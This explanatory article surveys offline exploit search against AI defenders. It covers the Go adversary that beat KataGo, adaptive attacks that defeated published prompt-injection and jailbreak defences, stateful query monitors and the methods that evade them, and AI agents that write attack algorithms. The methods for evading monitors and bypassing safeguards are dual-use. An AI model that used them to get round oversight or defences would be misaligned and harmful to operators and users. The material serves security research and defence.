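# Offline exploit search by attackers who hold a copy of a defending AI

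## What does an attacker gain from a copy of the defender?

Offline exploit search means testing attacks on a private copy of an AI system, or on a close imitation of it, before trying any on the real one. The *defender* is the live system under attack, such as a spam filter, a program that checks faces at a door, or a language model that decides which requests to carry out. An *exploit* is an input, or a series of interactions, that makes the defender act against its purpose. An attacker who searches offline can fail thousands of times without the defender's operators knowing, then make a single *live attempt*, an attack on the running system, with an exploit that worked in testing.

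In *A Research Agenda*, the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow (2019) illustrates the difference a copy makes with a guarded building. A guard photographs each visitor at the entrance, and a face-recognition system compares the photograph with a list of permitted visitors. An intruder tries to fool the system by wearing glasses with a confusing pattern on the frames. If the intruder can test glasses only at the door, each failure may lead to arrest, and repeated visits in different glasses increase the risk. But if the same system is on sale, the intruder can buy one, try on glasses at home until a pair works reliably, and go to the door once.

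The defender's accuracy deters attackers less when they have a copy. Suppose the system makes very few mistakes, even on people wearing adversarial glasses. This deters intruders who must experiment at the door, since most of them will fail and some will go to prison. Goodfellow calls the low error rate "merely a mitigating factor" when intruders can experiment at home. The organisation behind the break-in still has to recruit someone who has the skills for the job and whose face, with suitable glasses, passes for a face on the list, but it can do so with little danger, though the search may take a long time.

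Goodfellow compares this case with a detector of faked images. Attackers can upload many candidate fakes from anonymous accounts, watch which ones the detector flags, and spread one that gets through. They don't need a copy because failing on the live system does them no harm. A copy is therefore most useful when live failures would harm the attacker or attract attention. The attacker doesn't have to be cleverer than the defender to benefit from a copy, since the intruder with the glasses needs only time and a mirror.

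### Weights, copies and kinds of access

Most current AI systems are neural networks. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a network as a function made of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called *weights*, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear step before passing them on. Training adjusts the weights, starting from random values, until the network does its task well. Developers then usually freeze the weights and use the same ones for every user.

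A *copy* of the defender, in the strict sense, is the defender's own weights running on the attacker's machines. The attacker may have bought, downloaded or stolen them. A *surrogate* is a different model that imitates or resembles the defender. The *carry-over rate* is the share of exploits found offline that also work on the live defender. It should be close to one if the copy is exact, runs in the same surroundings as the live defender, and always gives the same response to the same input. For a surrogate, the rate can fall anywhere from zero to one.

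Security researchers classify attackers by what they know and what they can access. *White-box access* means full knowledge of the model, including its weights and internal computations. The definition used by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* also includes knowledge of the training data. NIST concedes that this is a very strong assumption, but says the main reason to make it is to test a system against the worst attacker it could face. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a defence that holds against an attacker with full knowledge also holds against one with less, though the reverse does not follow.

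*Black-box access* is the ability to send inputs and see outputs, as an ordinary customer of an online service can. *Gray-box access* lies between this and white-box access, and writers differ over what it covers. NIST applies the term to any partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's design without its weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) uses a narrower sense, which is the most useful for offline search, in which the attacker can run the model on any input but cannot read its weights. The paper notes that an attacker has this access whenever they can run a copy of the system, as with a commercial Go program. It also assumes that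 the weights of the system under attack stay fixed, which is normal for a deployed model and makes rehearsal most dependable.

### Information and unseen trials

A copy with readable weights gives an attacker information about how the defender works internally and an unlimited number of trials that nobody else sees. These two advantages are easy to confuse.

The most valuable piece of information is usually the *gradient*, a list of slopes giving how much the final error would rise or fall if each number in a calculation changed slightly. Developers train a network *f* by using gradients to find weights θ that make ℓ(*f*θ(*x*), *y*) small across many examples, where *x* is an input, *y* is the correct answer and the *loss* ℓ measures how wrong the network's answer is. An attacker with the weights can instead hold θ fixed and use gradients to find a small change δ to the input that makes ℓ(*f*θ(*x*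 + δ), *y*) large. At each step, the gradient gives the direction in which the defender's error grows fastest. An attacker without the weights cannot calculate the gradient, and has to change the input, look at the output and guess again.

This guidance matters because the failures an attacker wants may be very rare. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so a blind search could run for a long time and find nothing. A search that follows the slopes can rely less on luck. For image classifiers, Casper and colleagues report that gradient-guided attacks are much more effective than unguided ones and dominate the field.

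The advantage is less clear for language models. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but cannot make a similarly small change to a word, so the slopes do not lead directly to a usable input. Researchers have found ways around this, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box methods compete with white-box ones on language models, and that some of the most effective attacks come from people writing prompts by hand or guiding a program that writes them. White-box methods can produce a different sort of exploit, strings that look like gibberish and that neither a person nor a black-box search would be likely to find.

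An attacker who can read the weights can also use methods that are impossible with query access alone. They can study how the model represents a concept internally, alter those representations directly to see what would make it fail, or retrain the copy on a few examples to bring out behaviour that earlier training had suppressed. Anything found by retraining is only a lead, because the live defender has not been retrained and the attacker still needs an input that produces the same effect.

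Unseen trials are also valuable because operators who can see an attack being prepared can interrupt it. Chen and colleagues built a defence that does this, after observing that black-box attacks on image classifiers tend to send long runs of nearly identical queries. Their monitor stores every account's queries and measures the average distance between each new query and the most similar earlier ones. When that distance falls below a threshold, the operator cancels the account. They set the threshold so that only 0.1% of ordinary training images, sent in random order, would trigger it. They measured the attacker's effort by the number of accounts lost before the first success, assuming that each new account requires something like a valid credit card or phone number. The operator can also delay the ban by a random number of queries so that the attacker cannot tell which query triggered it.

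None of this works against an attacker who has a copy, because defenders, Chen and colleagues write, "have no visibility into the attacker's offline computation". The same holds for an attacker who works entirely on a surrogate and sends nothing to the live system until the end. Offline, the attacker loses no accounts, and no operator can make the feedback less informative. The defender's developers also get no record of failed attempts from which to learn what to repair.

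An attacker can have unlimited private trials without having inside information. Someone who buys a sealed product whose weights can't be read is in this position, with almost no knowledge of the internals. Some proposals for auditing AI systems provide inside information without private trials. Casper and colleagues describe arrangements in which an outside auditor runs white-box tests through a controlled interface, or in a secure room at the developer's premises, while the weights never leave the developer's control. The auditor can use the internals, but the developer can know what the auditor requests and object to particular requests.

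Trials can also partly make up for missing information. An attacker who cannot calculate a gradient can estimate one by sending many similar inputs and recording how the outputs differ. Casper and colleagues describe several black-box and grey-box attacks as inefficient versions of white-box ones because they use many queries to approximate what the weights would have given exactly. On a live service, Chen and colleagues' monitor is designed to detect such closely spaced queries. On a sealed copy, the attacker pays only for the computing. Sealing the weights inside a product that anyone can buy therefore slows the search but does not let the defender see it.

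An attacker who can only query the live service gets limited information about the model and limited secrecy. The outputs reveal more about the model if they include probabilities than if they are bare labels, and some trials may escape notice. Chen and colleagues tested attackers who disguised their queries to look ordinary, and reported that the monitor still caught them. A later paper, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), assumes an attacker who may hide the hostile queries among innocent ones or spread them over several accounts, so that each account shows only part of the sequence. Live monitoring makes each trial riskier for the attacker and gives the operators some chance to respond, but it cannot guarantee that they will notice in time.

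An attacker with a copy of the defender can do all the exploration offline. Goodfellow's calculation for repeated attacks counts the time a live attacker spends searching for a first mistake, but Goodfellow observes that someone who has screened inputs on a private copy begins the real attack at full strength.

### Offline testing in security practice

Security practitioners already treat offline preparation as an ordinary stage of an attack. *ATLAS* (2020) is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, which the American non-profit MITRE still updates. One of its headings covers preparing attacks, and MITRE notes there that attackers can do some of this work offline, which makes it difficult to prevent.

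MITRE's entry *Verify Attack* describes an adversary who confirms that an attack works, either through the target's public interface or on an offline copy of the model. The adversary gains confidence in the method and can choose when to strike. MITRE adds that this verification may be hard to detect, because it takes very few queries or none, and that an attack tested once can be used against many devices if they all run copies of the same model. A related entry, *Full AI Model Access*, covers an adversary who steals a model to build and test attacks where their behaviour is hard to observe.

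MITRE grades both techniques "Demonstrated", one step below "Realized", which is for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. The catalogue's examples include a 2020 exercise by Microsoft's AI red team, which tests the company's systems by attacking them. The team set out to disrupt an internal service on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. It found a valid account, extracted data, and combined these conventional steps with adversarial inputs that it worked on both offline and online. A grade based on exercises is little evidence of how often criminals or states do the same. Successful private rehearsal leaves few traces, so a shortage of known incidents is only weak evidence that it is rare.

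Some attackers can rehearse without possessing a copy. MITRE notes that many applications use the same few large models through a provider's interface, and so share those models' weaknesses. An attacker can search for a weakness as a customer of the provider, then exploit it in a separate application built on the same model. The application's operators would not see the search, although the provider might.

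The stakes are unusually high for an AI that must uphold a fixed set of values for centuries. Such an AI would be part of what Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman call *lock-in*, in which some values or institutions stay in control for a very long time. Over centuries, many attackers could each search for exploits for as long as they liked, and a single successful manipulation might end the arrangement.

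There are three main proposals for removing the attacker's advantage. Operators could keep the weights secret, so no attacker has a copy to search. They could build randomness into the defender, so an exploit that works offline might fail on the live system. Or they could update the defender continually, so any copy is soon out of date.

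## How much does private search improve the odds?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker sends a classifier ordinary, unaltered inputs until it gets one wrong. Every defence the paper surveyed was vulnerable to this, because every one made some mistakes on ordinary test data. The paper gives the example of "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. People with no apparent expertise in machine learning fooled it with pictures of objects such as a granola bar and a traffic cone, and posted the results on Twitter.

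Goodfellow, a co-author of that paper, later calculated what happens if the attacker keeps repeating the first mistake. Suppose a classifier gets a fraction *r* of ordinary inputs wrong and always gives the same answer to the same input. An attacker who can send *m* inputs, chosen at random, will need 1/*r* tries on average to find a mistake. The attacker can then send the same input *m* − 1/*r* more times, and the classifier will get it wrong every time. The error rate under attack is therefore

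(*m* − 1/*r*) / *m* = 1 − 1/(*rm*).

In Goodfellow's example, the classifier is wrong 2% of the time (*r* = 0.02) and the attacker can send 10,000 inputs. The attacker finds the first mistake after about 50 tries, then sends the same input for the remaining 9,950. Counting the first mistake, the classifier is wrong on 99.51% of the inputs.

Improving the classifier's accuracy helps little. As long as *r* is above zero, the error rate under attack approaches 100% as *m* grows. To keep it to 5% over 10,000 inputs, *r* would have to fall to about one in 10,000, and Goodfellow suspects that for many tasks no classifier could do that well. Adversarial training, which trains a model to resist attacks by exposing it to them, generally doesn't reduce *r* and often increases it.

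The search is harder for an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer. Goodfellow roughly adjusts for this by dividing *r* by the number of possible answers. With ten answers, finding the first useful mistake in the example would take about 500 tries, and the error rate would still reach 95%. A speech recogniser can output a vast number of different sentences, so a targeted test set attack is not much use against it.

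These figures assume a blind search. In a dissenting passage of the 2018 paper, Goodfellow argues that security usually depends on how easily an attacker can find and repeat a mistake, and whether other models share it, rather than on how much of the input space the mistakes fill. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment on an artificial dataset in which attackers could reliably find errors in a model that failed on fewer than one in 100 million ordinary inputs. An attacker who can read the weights may therefore need far fewer than 1/*r* trials.

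### The risk of capture

The test set attack takes only the attacker's time. The simple model below adds a risk of capture. It is an illustration and does not come from the research literature.

Let *s* be the probability that a live attempt succeeds, and *d* the probability that the defender's operators catch an attempt that fails. Capture ends the attack. If an attempt fails and nobody notices, which has probability (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*), the attacker can try again with the same prospects as before. The chance *P* of succeeding before capture therefore satisfies

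*P* = *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)*P*,

and solving for *P* gives

*P* = *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*).

Suppose one attempt in a thousand succeeds and operators catch one failure in ten, so that *s* = 0.001 and *d* = 0.1. The attacker then has about a 1% chance of succeeding before being caught, because finding an exploit takes about a thousand attempts and operators catch the attacker after ten failures on average.

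An attacker with a perfect copy of a deterministic defender, meaning one that always responds to the same input in the same way, can make those thousand attempts in private. An exploit that works on the copy will then work on the first live attempt. A thousand private trials have about a 63% chance of turning up at least one exploit, and 3,000 trials have about a 95% chance. Because the attacker can continue until one appears, private search raises the chance of success from 1% to near certainty.

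This gain depends on *d*. When exploits are rare, a perfect copy multiplies the attacker's chance of success by about 1 + *d*/*s*, or roughly a hundred in this example. If operators never catch a failure, a live attacker will eventually succeed without a copy, so having one only saves time. Goodfellow's uploader of faked images, who works from anonymous accounts, is close to that position.

Capture also has to be final to limit an attacker to one attempt. An attacker who loses an account and opens another gets another 1% chance, and a hundred accounts give an overall chance of about 63%. Catching failures is therefore a much stronger defence at a guarded door, where a captured intruder is arrested, than on a website where anyone can register again.

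### What an imperfect copy is worth

If the copy is imperfect, or the attacker has only a surrogate, some exploits that work offline will fail on the live defender. The carry-over rate *c* then replaces *s* in the formula, because each live attempt uses an exploit that has already worked offline. With *c* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.5, the attacker has one chance in three of succeeding, compared with about one in 500 without private search.

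| Carry-over rate | Operators catch 10% of failures | Operators catch 50% | Operators catch all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 91% | 67% | 50% |
| 20% | 71% | 33% | 20% |
| 5% | 34% | 10% | 5% |
| 1% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| No private search (*s* = 0.001) | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

*Chance that the attacker succeeds before capture, in the illustrative model.*

Even a poor copy helps the attacker a lot. At a carry-over rate of only 1%, the attacker does about ten times better than with no private search. The search also takes little extra work, because a few exploits are usually enough. At 20% carry-over and 50% detection, the attacker makes fewer than two live attempts on average before succeeding or being detected.

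When the carry-over rate is 100%, detection makes no difference because there are no failures to catch. A remedy therefore has to deny the attacker a copy or lower the carry-over rate. Keeping the weights secret denies the attacker a copy, while randomness and continual updates are meant to lower the carry-over rate. Goodfellow doubts that randomness is enough if the model is otherwise fixed, and recommends models that keep changing. Detection becomes useful once the carry-over rate is low. At a carry-over rate of 5%, catching 50% of failures instead of 10% cuts the attacker's chance of success from 34% to 10%.

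Chen and colleagues lowered the carry-over rate by training a classifier on attacks against several other models. They altered images to fool a surrogate, then showed them to separate classifiers. In one test, 73.8% of the images fooled an ordinary classifier, but only 14.4% fooled the one with this training. The training also raised the error rate on unaltered images from 7.8% to 14.6%. By Goodfellow's formula, an attacker who would accept any mistake would now find one after about seven tries instead of thirteen.

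The model treats live attempts as independent, but often they are not. Exploits found on the same surrogate may all depend on a weakness that the live defender lacks. In the extreme case, a 20% carry-over rate could mean a 20% chance that every exploit works and otherwise none do. The attacker's chance of success would then be 20% however many exploits they had, and they would have reason to give up after the first failure.

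Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. A failed attempt may reveal something about the defender that makes the next one more likely to succeed, and most black-box attacks rely on this. Operators can learn from failures too, by repairing the weakness or recognising later attempts that resemble earlier ones.

### Detecting a search from its queries

Chen and colleagues built a monitor that flags accounts sending runs of similar images. To measure similarity, they trained a neural network to convert each image into 256 numbers, so that two versions of one picture get similar numbers even after a rotation or a change in brightness. The monitor compares each new query with the 50 most similar earlier ones from the same account.

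The test classifier sorted small colour images from CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, into ten classes. Two well-known black-box attacks always succeeded eventually, but they set off an average of 6,377 and 288 alarms per success, and the attacker would have lost an account with each alarm. Both figures work out at about one alarm per 51 queries, the highest rate possible because the monitor needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and clears the account's history after each alarm.

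Chen and colleagues then tried to evade their own monitor. Their most effective disguise was a second neural network, trained to make successive queries look different without changing how the classifier labelled them. It reduced the alarms to 97 per success, and the attack worked 76% of the time. An attacker could in principle avoid every alarm by waiting for the monitor to delete old queries. If the operator kept them for 100 hours, the waiting would take more than a year.

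One of Chen and colleagues' attacks moved part of the search offline. The attacker sent widely spaced variations of an image to the live classifier, trained a surrogate on the answers, and looked for an exploit on the surrogate. This attack set off 82 alarms, the fewest of any they tried, but succeeded only 14% of the time. The monitor misses any search carried out wholly offline. It also does nothing against the test set attack, because the unrelated images it sends do not resemble one another. The classifier was 92% accurate, so they expected an attacker to find a mistake after about 13 images.

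Banning accounts is a weak response if accounts are cheap. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a monitor that compares each query with recent queries from all accounts and rejects any that are too similar. The monitor reduces each image to a short fingerprint so it can search a large history quickly. It detected most of the attacks tested within two to six queries, and none succeeded when the operator rejected every flagged query. Under Chen and colleagues' monitor, which flagged fewer than 2% of the attack queries, persistent attackers succeeded between 78% and 100% of the time.

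This advantage did not last. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested attacks that adapt to the monitor's responses. They tried them against four defences, including Chen and colleagues' monitor and Blacklight. With the monitors still active, the best of these attacks raised the success rate to almost 100%, from close to zero under the strongest defence. The monitors' refusals gave the attackers information about which queries would pass, so a high initial detection rate did not protect the defender for long. Feng and colleagues estimated that the extra queries would cost between $1 and $18 on commercial services.

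Later monitors catch more of these attacks by judging the whole sequence of queries together. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each query to the earlier ones it most resembles and looks for the branching pattern that a search tends to produce. Feng and colleagues' method succeeded 4.08% of the time against this defence, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight, and the false-positive rate was 0.04%. The defence did worst on CIFAR-10, where one attack still succeeded 20% of the time. On some images that attack needed fewer than ten queries, so the monitor had few to compare.

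*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* adds a check on how the classifier's confidence changes over time. Confidence tends to drift during an attack, because each query builds on the last answer, but it shows no such trend across similar innocent images, such as frames from a security camera. The new monitor's false-positive rate on large photographs averaged 6%, compared with 42% for Blacklight at its default settings. It detected almost all the attack queries in these tests and needed about 20 to 45 queries to identify an attack. The paper also reports a simple way to evade Blacklight that requires little probing of the monitor.

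Better tuning cannot remove the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms, which Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) proved for monitors of this kind in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. In their simplest case, the monitor sorts images into cells and flags any query that lands in the same cell as an earlier one. If *q* is the chance that the attacker's variation moves an image from the centre of its cell into another, and *f* is the false-positive rate, the detection rate can be no higher than 1 − *q*(1 − *f*). When *q* is one half and the operator tolerates almost no false alarms, the monitor will miss at least about half of these variations. Larger cells would catch more of them but would also group more unrelated images together.

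All these monitors were built for image classifiers, where a search produces many slightly different pictures. Operators of language models often have to judge whether a conversation is becoming harmful. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tests a monitor that scores each turn of a conversation for harm and raises an alarm when the scores accumulate. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful *jailbreak*, meaning the user got the model to do something its developers had trained it to refuse. The monitor raised no alarm in 2,220 of those, or 88%. It raised alarms slightly more often when no jailbreak succeeded (15% of conversations) than when one did (12%). The method depends on attacks looking more harmful as they proceed, but in role-play attacks each message can be polite and harmless on its own.

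Comparing conversations across accounts works better, at least while attackers are still experimenting. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who divide a hacking task among many accounts so that each request looks like ordinary engineering. Their monitor groups related conversations from different users and sends suspicious groups to a language model for review. With 100 innocent conversations to each harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attacks, while a monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 55%. Both raised false alarms in 1.47% of innocent conversations. With only ten innocent conversations to each harmful one, the new monitor caught more than 80% of attacks, but with more false alarms. Brown and colleagues report that the new monitor's advantage narrows as innocent traffic becomes very large.

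Six testers also attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, with full knowledge of how it worked. They made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user names. Although the monitor was designed for divided tasks, it also helped catch ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers kept reusing variants of the same prompt under different names. An attacker who develops the prompt on a private copy can keep those variants off the live system.

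## What have attackers achieved against models they could study freely?

The clearest demonstration of private search comes from the board game Go. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat KataGo, which plays far better than any human and was then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo but lost to human amateurs.

### Training against a frozen opponent

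KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each next move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses both to look ahead through likely continuations, and KataGo plays better when it examines more positions before moving. Go programmers call each position examined a *visit*. KataGo's developers trained the network by *self-play*, in which KataGo played against itself and the network was trained to imitate the moves the search chose and to predict the winner.

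Wang and colleagues kept most of this method but changed the opponent. The adversary began with random weights and played against a copy of KataGo whose weights stayed fixed. Like KataGo, it looked ahead before each move, but when its search reached KataGo's turn, it ran KataGo's network to find the reply instead of assuming a good one. This step relied on gray-box access to the copy. After each batch of games, the researchers updated only the adversary, using only the turns on which it had moved, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than just imitate it.

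An ordinary Go program avoids moves that a good opponent would punish. The adversary could play such a move whenever the copy indicated that KataGo would not punish it.

A player with random weights loses almost every game against a champion and learns little from losing. KataGo's developers had published its whole training history, so Wang and colleagues started the adversary against an early, weak version. Each time the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, they moved it to a later version. Once it could beat the strongest version playing without search, they gradually let KataGo search more.

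The first adversary exploited the rules by getting KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of the time, and training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues blocked this strategy by adding a rule about when KataGo could pass, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a second adversary against the modified program. It won differently, by drawing KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

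This second adversary won all 1,000 games when the original KataGo played without search. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour. Training the adversary in private trials took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

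### Why skill did not protect KataGo

The best evidence that the adversary had found a specific weakness in KataGo is that it beat KataGo, which beats human professionals, but lost to amateurs. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits did not help it, which suggests that it won mainly through what it had learned about KataGo rather than by looking further ahead.

KataGo learned by playing against itself, which had probably removed the mistakes that self-play could easily find. But self-play had probably produced few ring positions, because a strong player has little reason to steer towards a position that a sound opponent would win. KataGo's network typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate collapsed only when the ring was about to be captured, often one move before.

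More search reduced KataGo's losses from nearly all games to about three in four, so ability gave some protection. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before a weak player found them using a copy. Wang and colleagues also cite Timbers and colleagues, who used a similar method on a replica of AlphaZero, another strong Go program, and won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

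Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. Its underlying strategy transferred much better. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied records of the adversary's games and then, without any program's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. Others have since used the same strategy to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and several other programs. KataGo's developers trained it on ring positions, but the adversary began to win again after more training of its own.

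An exact sequence of moves may fail against a slightly different opponent, even when a person who understands the weakness can adapt the attack. How often an attack carries over can therefore depend on whether the attacker brings only the moves or an understanding of the weakness.

### Twelve published defences

Language models accept any text, so an attacker has many more things to try than in Go, where the rules are fixed. Success is also harder to define, because there is no clear winner as there is in Go. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences for language models. Some of the defences target jailbreaks, and others target *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them instead of its user's.

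Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. They had usually tested fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose searches not adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and set no strict limit on computing. They considered three levels of access, which were white-box, black-box with the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, and black-box with only the final text.

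The attackers used four kinds of search. In each, the attacker proposes an input, scores the result, keeps what looks promising and tries again.

- Gradient methods use the weights to estimate which changes to the text would bring the model closer to the output the attacker wants.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks, rewarding it when they come close to working.
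- Evolutionary search keeps a pool of candidate attacks and has a language model rewrite the better ones.
- Human attackers do the same by hand, with more imagination and far fewer attempts.

Two defences that add or mark text in the prompt let through as few as 1% of the standard attacks in a test of AI agents, but evolutionary search succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign, a version of Meta's open Llama model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2% to 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against two other defences that relied on training. Attacks got past three of the four filters, which are separate models that screen inputs for attacks, more than 90% of the time. They got past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

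These figures depend partly on the model being defended. Against GPT-5 Mini, one of the stronger models in the test, evolutionary search succeeded 47% to 81% of the time, depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise those rates, but they did not show this.

Attacks on one defence, MELON, give a rough estimate of how much inside information helps an attacker. MELON runs the model a second time with a different request and checks whether the model takes the same actions. Evolutionary search beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know the defence existed and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked, so most of the success came from trial and error alone.

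To test human attacks, Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. As a group, they beat every challenge, including 29 scenarios that evolutionary search also attempted, where the search succeeded on 69%. The group had the advantage of many independent attempts. Three contestants each tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

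Most individual attempts failed. Against GPT-5 Mini with a defence in place, between 0.2% and 1.3% of contestants' submissions succeeded, though many of the submissions came from beginners. The automated search needed fewer attempts than those rates suggest. When it succeeded, the median number of queries ranged from 13 for the easiest combinations of model and defence to 110 for the hardest. Nobody in these experiments penalised failure. If operators instead caught one failed attempt in ten, as in the earlier illustration, an attacker without a copy who needed 13 attempts would have a 28% chance of succeeding before being caught. An attacker who needed 110 would have about one chance in 100,000.

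### Readable weights against free trials

Nasr and colleagues call gradient methods "still unreliable" for language models and recommend methods that work directly on text. The standard gradient method, GCG, also takes a lot of computation. The original version runs for 500 rounds and tests 512 candidates in each to produce one short string.

Their own experiments give this judgement little support, because they used a gradient method on only one of the 12 defences. It succeeded 96% of the time there, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. Some of their reinforcement-learning attacks also used the model's output probabilities, which a live service may not reveal but a copy would.

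*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) supports them on the amount of computing needed. It measured how much computing different jailbreaks use before half of them succeed. On Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, GCG needed about 400 trillion operations per request on average. A black-box method in which another language model keeps rewriting the request needed 39 trillion, and one that tries ready-made templates needed 23 trillion. On a version of the model with about a fourteenth as many weights, the figures were 20, 16 and 8 trillion, so GCG's disadvantage was greater against the larger model. However, Ehghaghi and colleagues stopped every attack after ten steps, a small fraction of GCG's usual run.

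GCG also does badly against models trained to resist it. *SecPO* (2026) reports success rates of 5.8% and 8.7% against two adversarially trained versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. On the evidence available in 2025, then, an attacker on a language model gained more from unlimited trials than from access to the weights.

### AI agents that design attacks

*Claudini*, first published in March 2026, made gradient methods much stronger. Researchers gave AI coding agents a library of more than 30 published attack methods, the results each had achieved, and a program for scoring new ones. The agents wrote algorithms that search for attacks, rather than the attack texts themselves. An agent would propose a change, program it, run it within a fixed computing budget and use the result to choose its next change, without a human directing each step.

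The agents developed these methods on three small models, using the harmless task of making a model output a random string. The researchers then tried the best methods on the largest version of Meta-SecAlign, a 70-billion-weight model that the agents had not worked on. The aim was to make it output one fixed word instead of carrying out the user's instruction. The best new methods succeeded on all 50 test instructions, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method after extensive tuning.

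Much of this progress came from existing human work. When the main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, started with only GCG and an internet connection, its best error score on the random-string task was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library (lower is better). Most of the progress came from combining published ideas and adjusting their settings, and new ideas were rare.

*Claudini* makes stolen weights more useful because the attacker no longer needs an expert to get good results from them. The attacker can also prepare the search algorithm in advance on other models, and needs the defender's weights only for the final run. But the 82% that *Claudini* improved on came from earlier methods with the same access to the weights. Nasr and colleagues had already beaten the same model 96% of the time without reading its weights, on a harder task that required the model to take an action the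 attacker chose.

In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the closest comparison so far. They built HoS, a defence that reduces how much attention a model pays to untrusted text. They then attacked three versions of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI: one without an added defence, one trained with the method behind Meta-SecAlign, and one with HoS. The black-box attacker was a language model trained by reinforcement learning. The white-box attack was an algorithm that an AI agent had adapted to HoS over 50 rounds, starting from one of the *Claudini* algorithms. Both had to make the model take a harmful action in the same 100 test cases.

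| Defender | Black-box reinforcement learning | White-box search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, no added defence | 97% | 95% |
| With Meta-SecAlign's training | 85% | 100% |
| With HoS | 10% | 90% |

*Success rates on the 100 shared test cases. The black-box column gives the best attacker's result with the models set to a medium level of reasoning.*

Reading the weights didn't help the attacker against the undefended model, but it turned occasional success into near-certain success against the best-defended one. Part of that gap comes from the experimental set-up. The black-box attacker trained on other cases and then wrote one attack for each test case without feedback, whereas the white-box search started afresh on every case and counted as successful if any string it found worked. An attacker with an exact copy could also make many attempts in practice, by testing all the strings offline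 and sending only one that works. The black-box attacker's success rate against HoS rose to 36% when the researchers set the model to a low level of reasoning.

Adapting the attack mattered at least as much as access to the weights. The original *Claudini* algorithm, before the 50 rounds, had the same access but succeeded in only 2% of these cases against HoS.

The result is weaker on a larger model. Shilov and colleagues gave the white-box attack 50 times as much computing against the 70-billion-weight Llama, but had enough computing for only 20 cases, which came from a different test. The attack succeeded in 12 of them without a defence, 6 against Meta-SecAlign and 7 against HoS. Making Meta-SecAlign output a chosen word every time is evidently much easier than making it carry out a chosen action. An attack using reinforcement learning succeeded in 82% of the original 100 cases against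 Meta-SecAlign and 1% against HoS.

These results suggest that free trials are enough when at least some of them succeed. When almost none do, a black-box attacker has little to guide its search. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two earlier reinforcement-learning methods never found a success against the most advanced models, so they received no reward to learn from. It adds that OpenAI reports success with an internal attacking model called GPT-Red, whose details are unpublished. An attacker who can read the weights can use gradients to make progress before any attack succeeds. In Go, Wang and colleagues dealt with the same difficulty without gradients by starting the adversary on weaker opponents.

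Black-box attackers can also succeed with very little feedback. The attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) got past some of the strongest safeguards in commercial use by learning only whether each query had triggered them. The search triggers the safeguards many times, and Davies and colleagues recommend that operators look for patterns across many queries. Operators would not see those queries if the attacker ran the search on a private copy.

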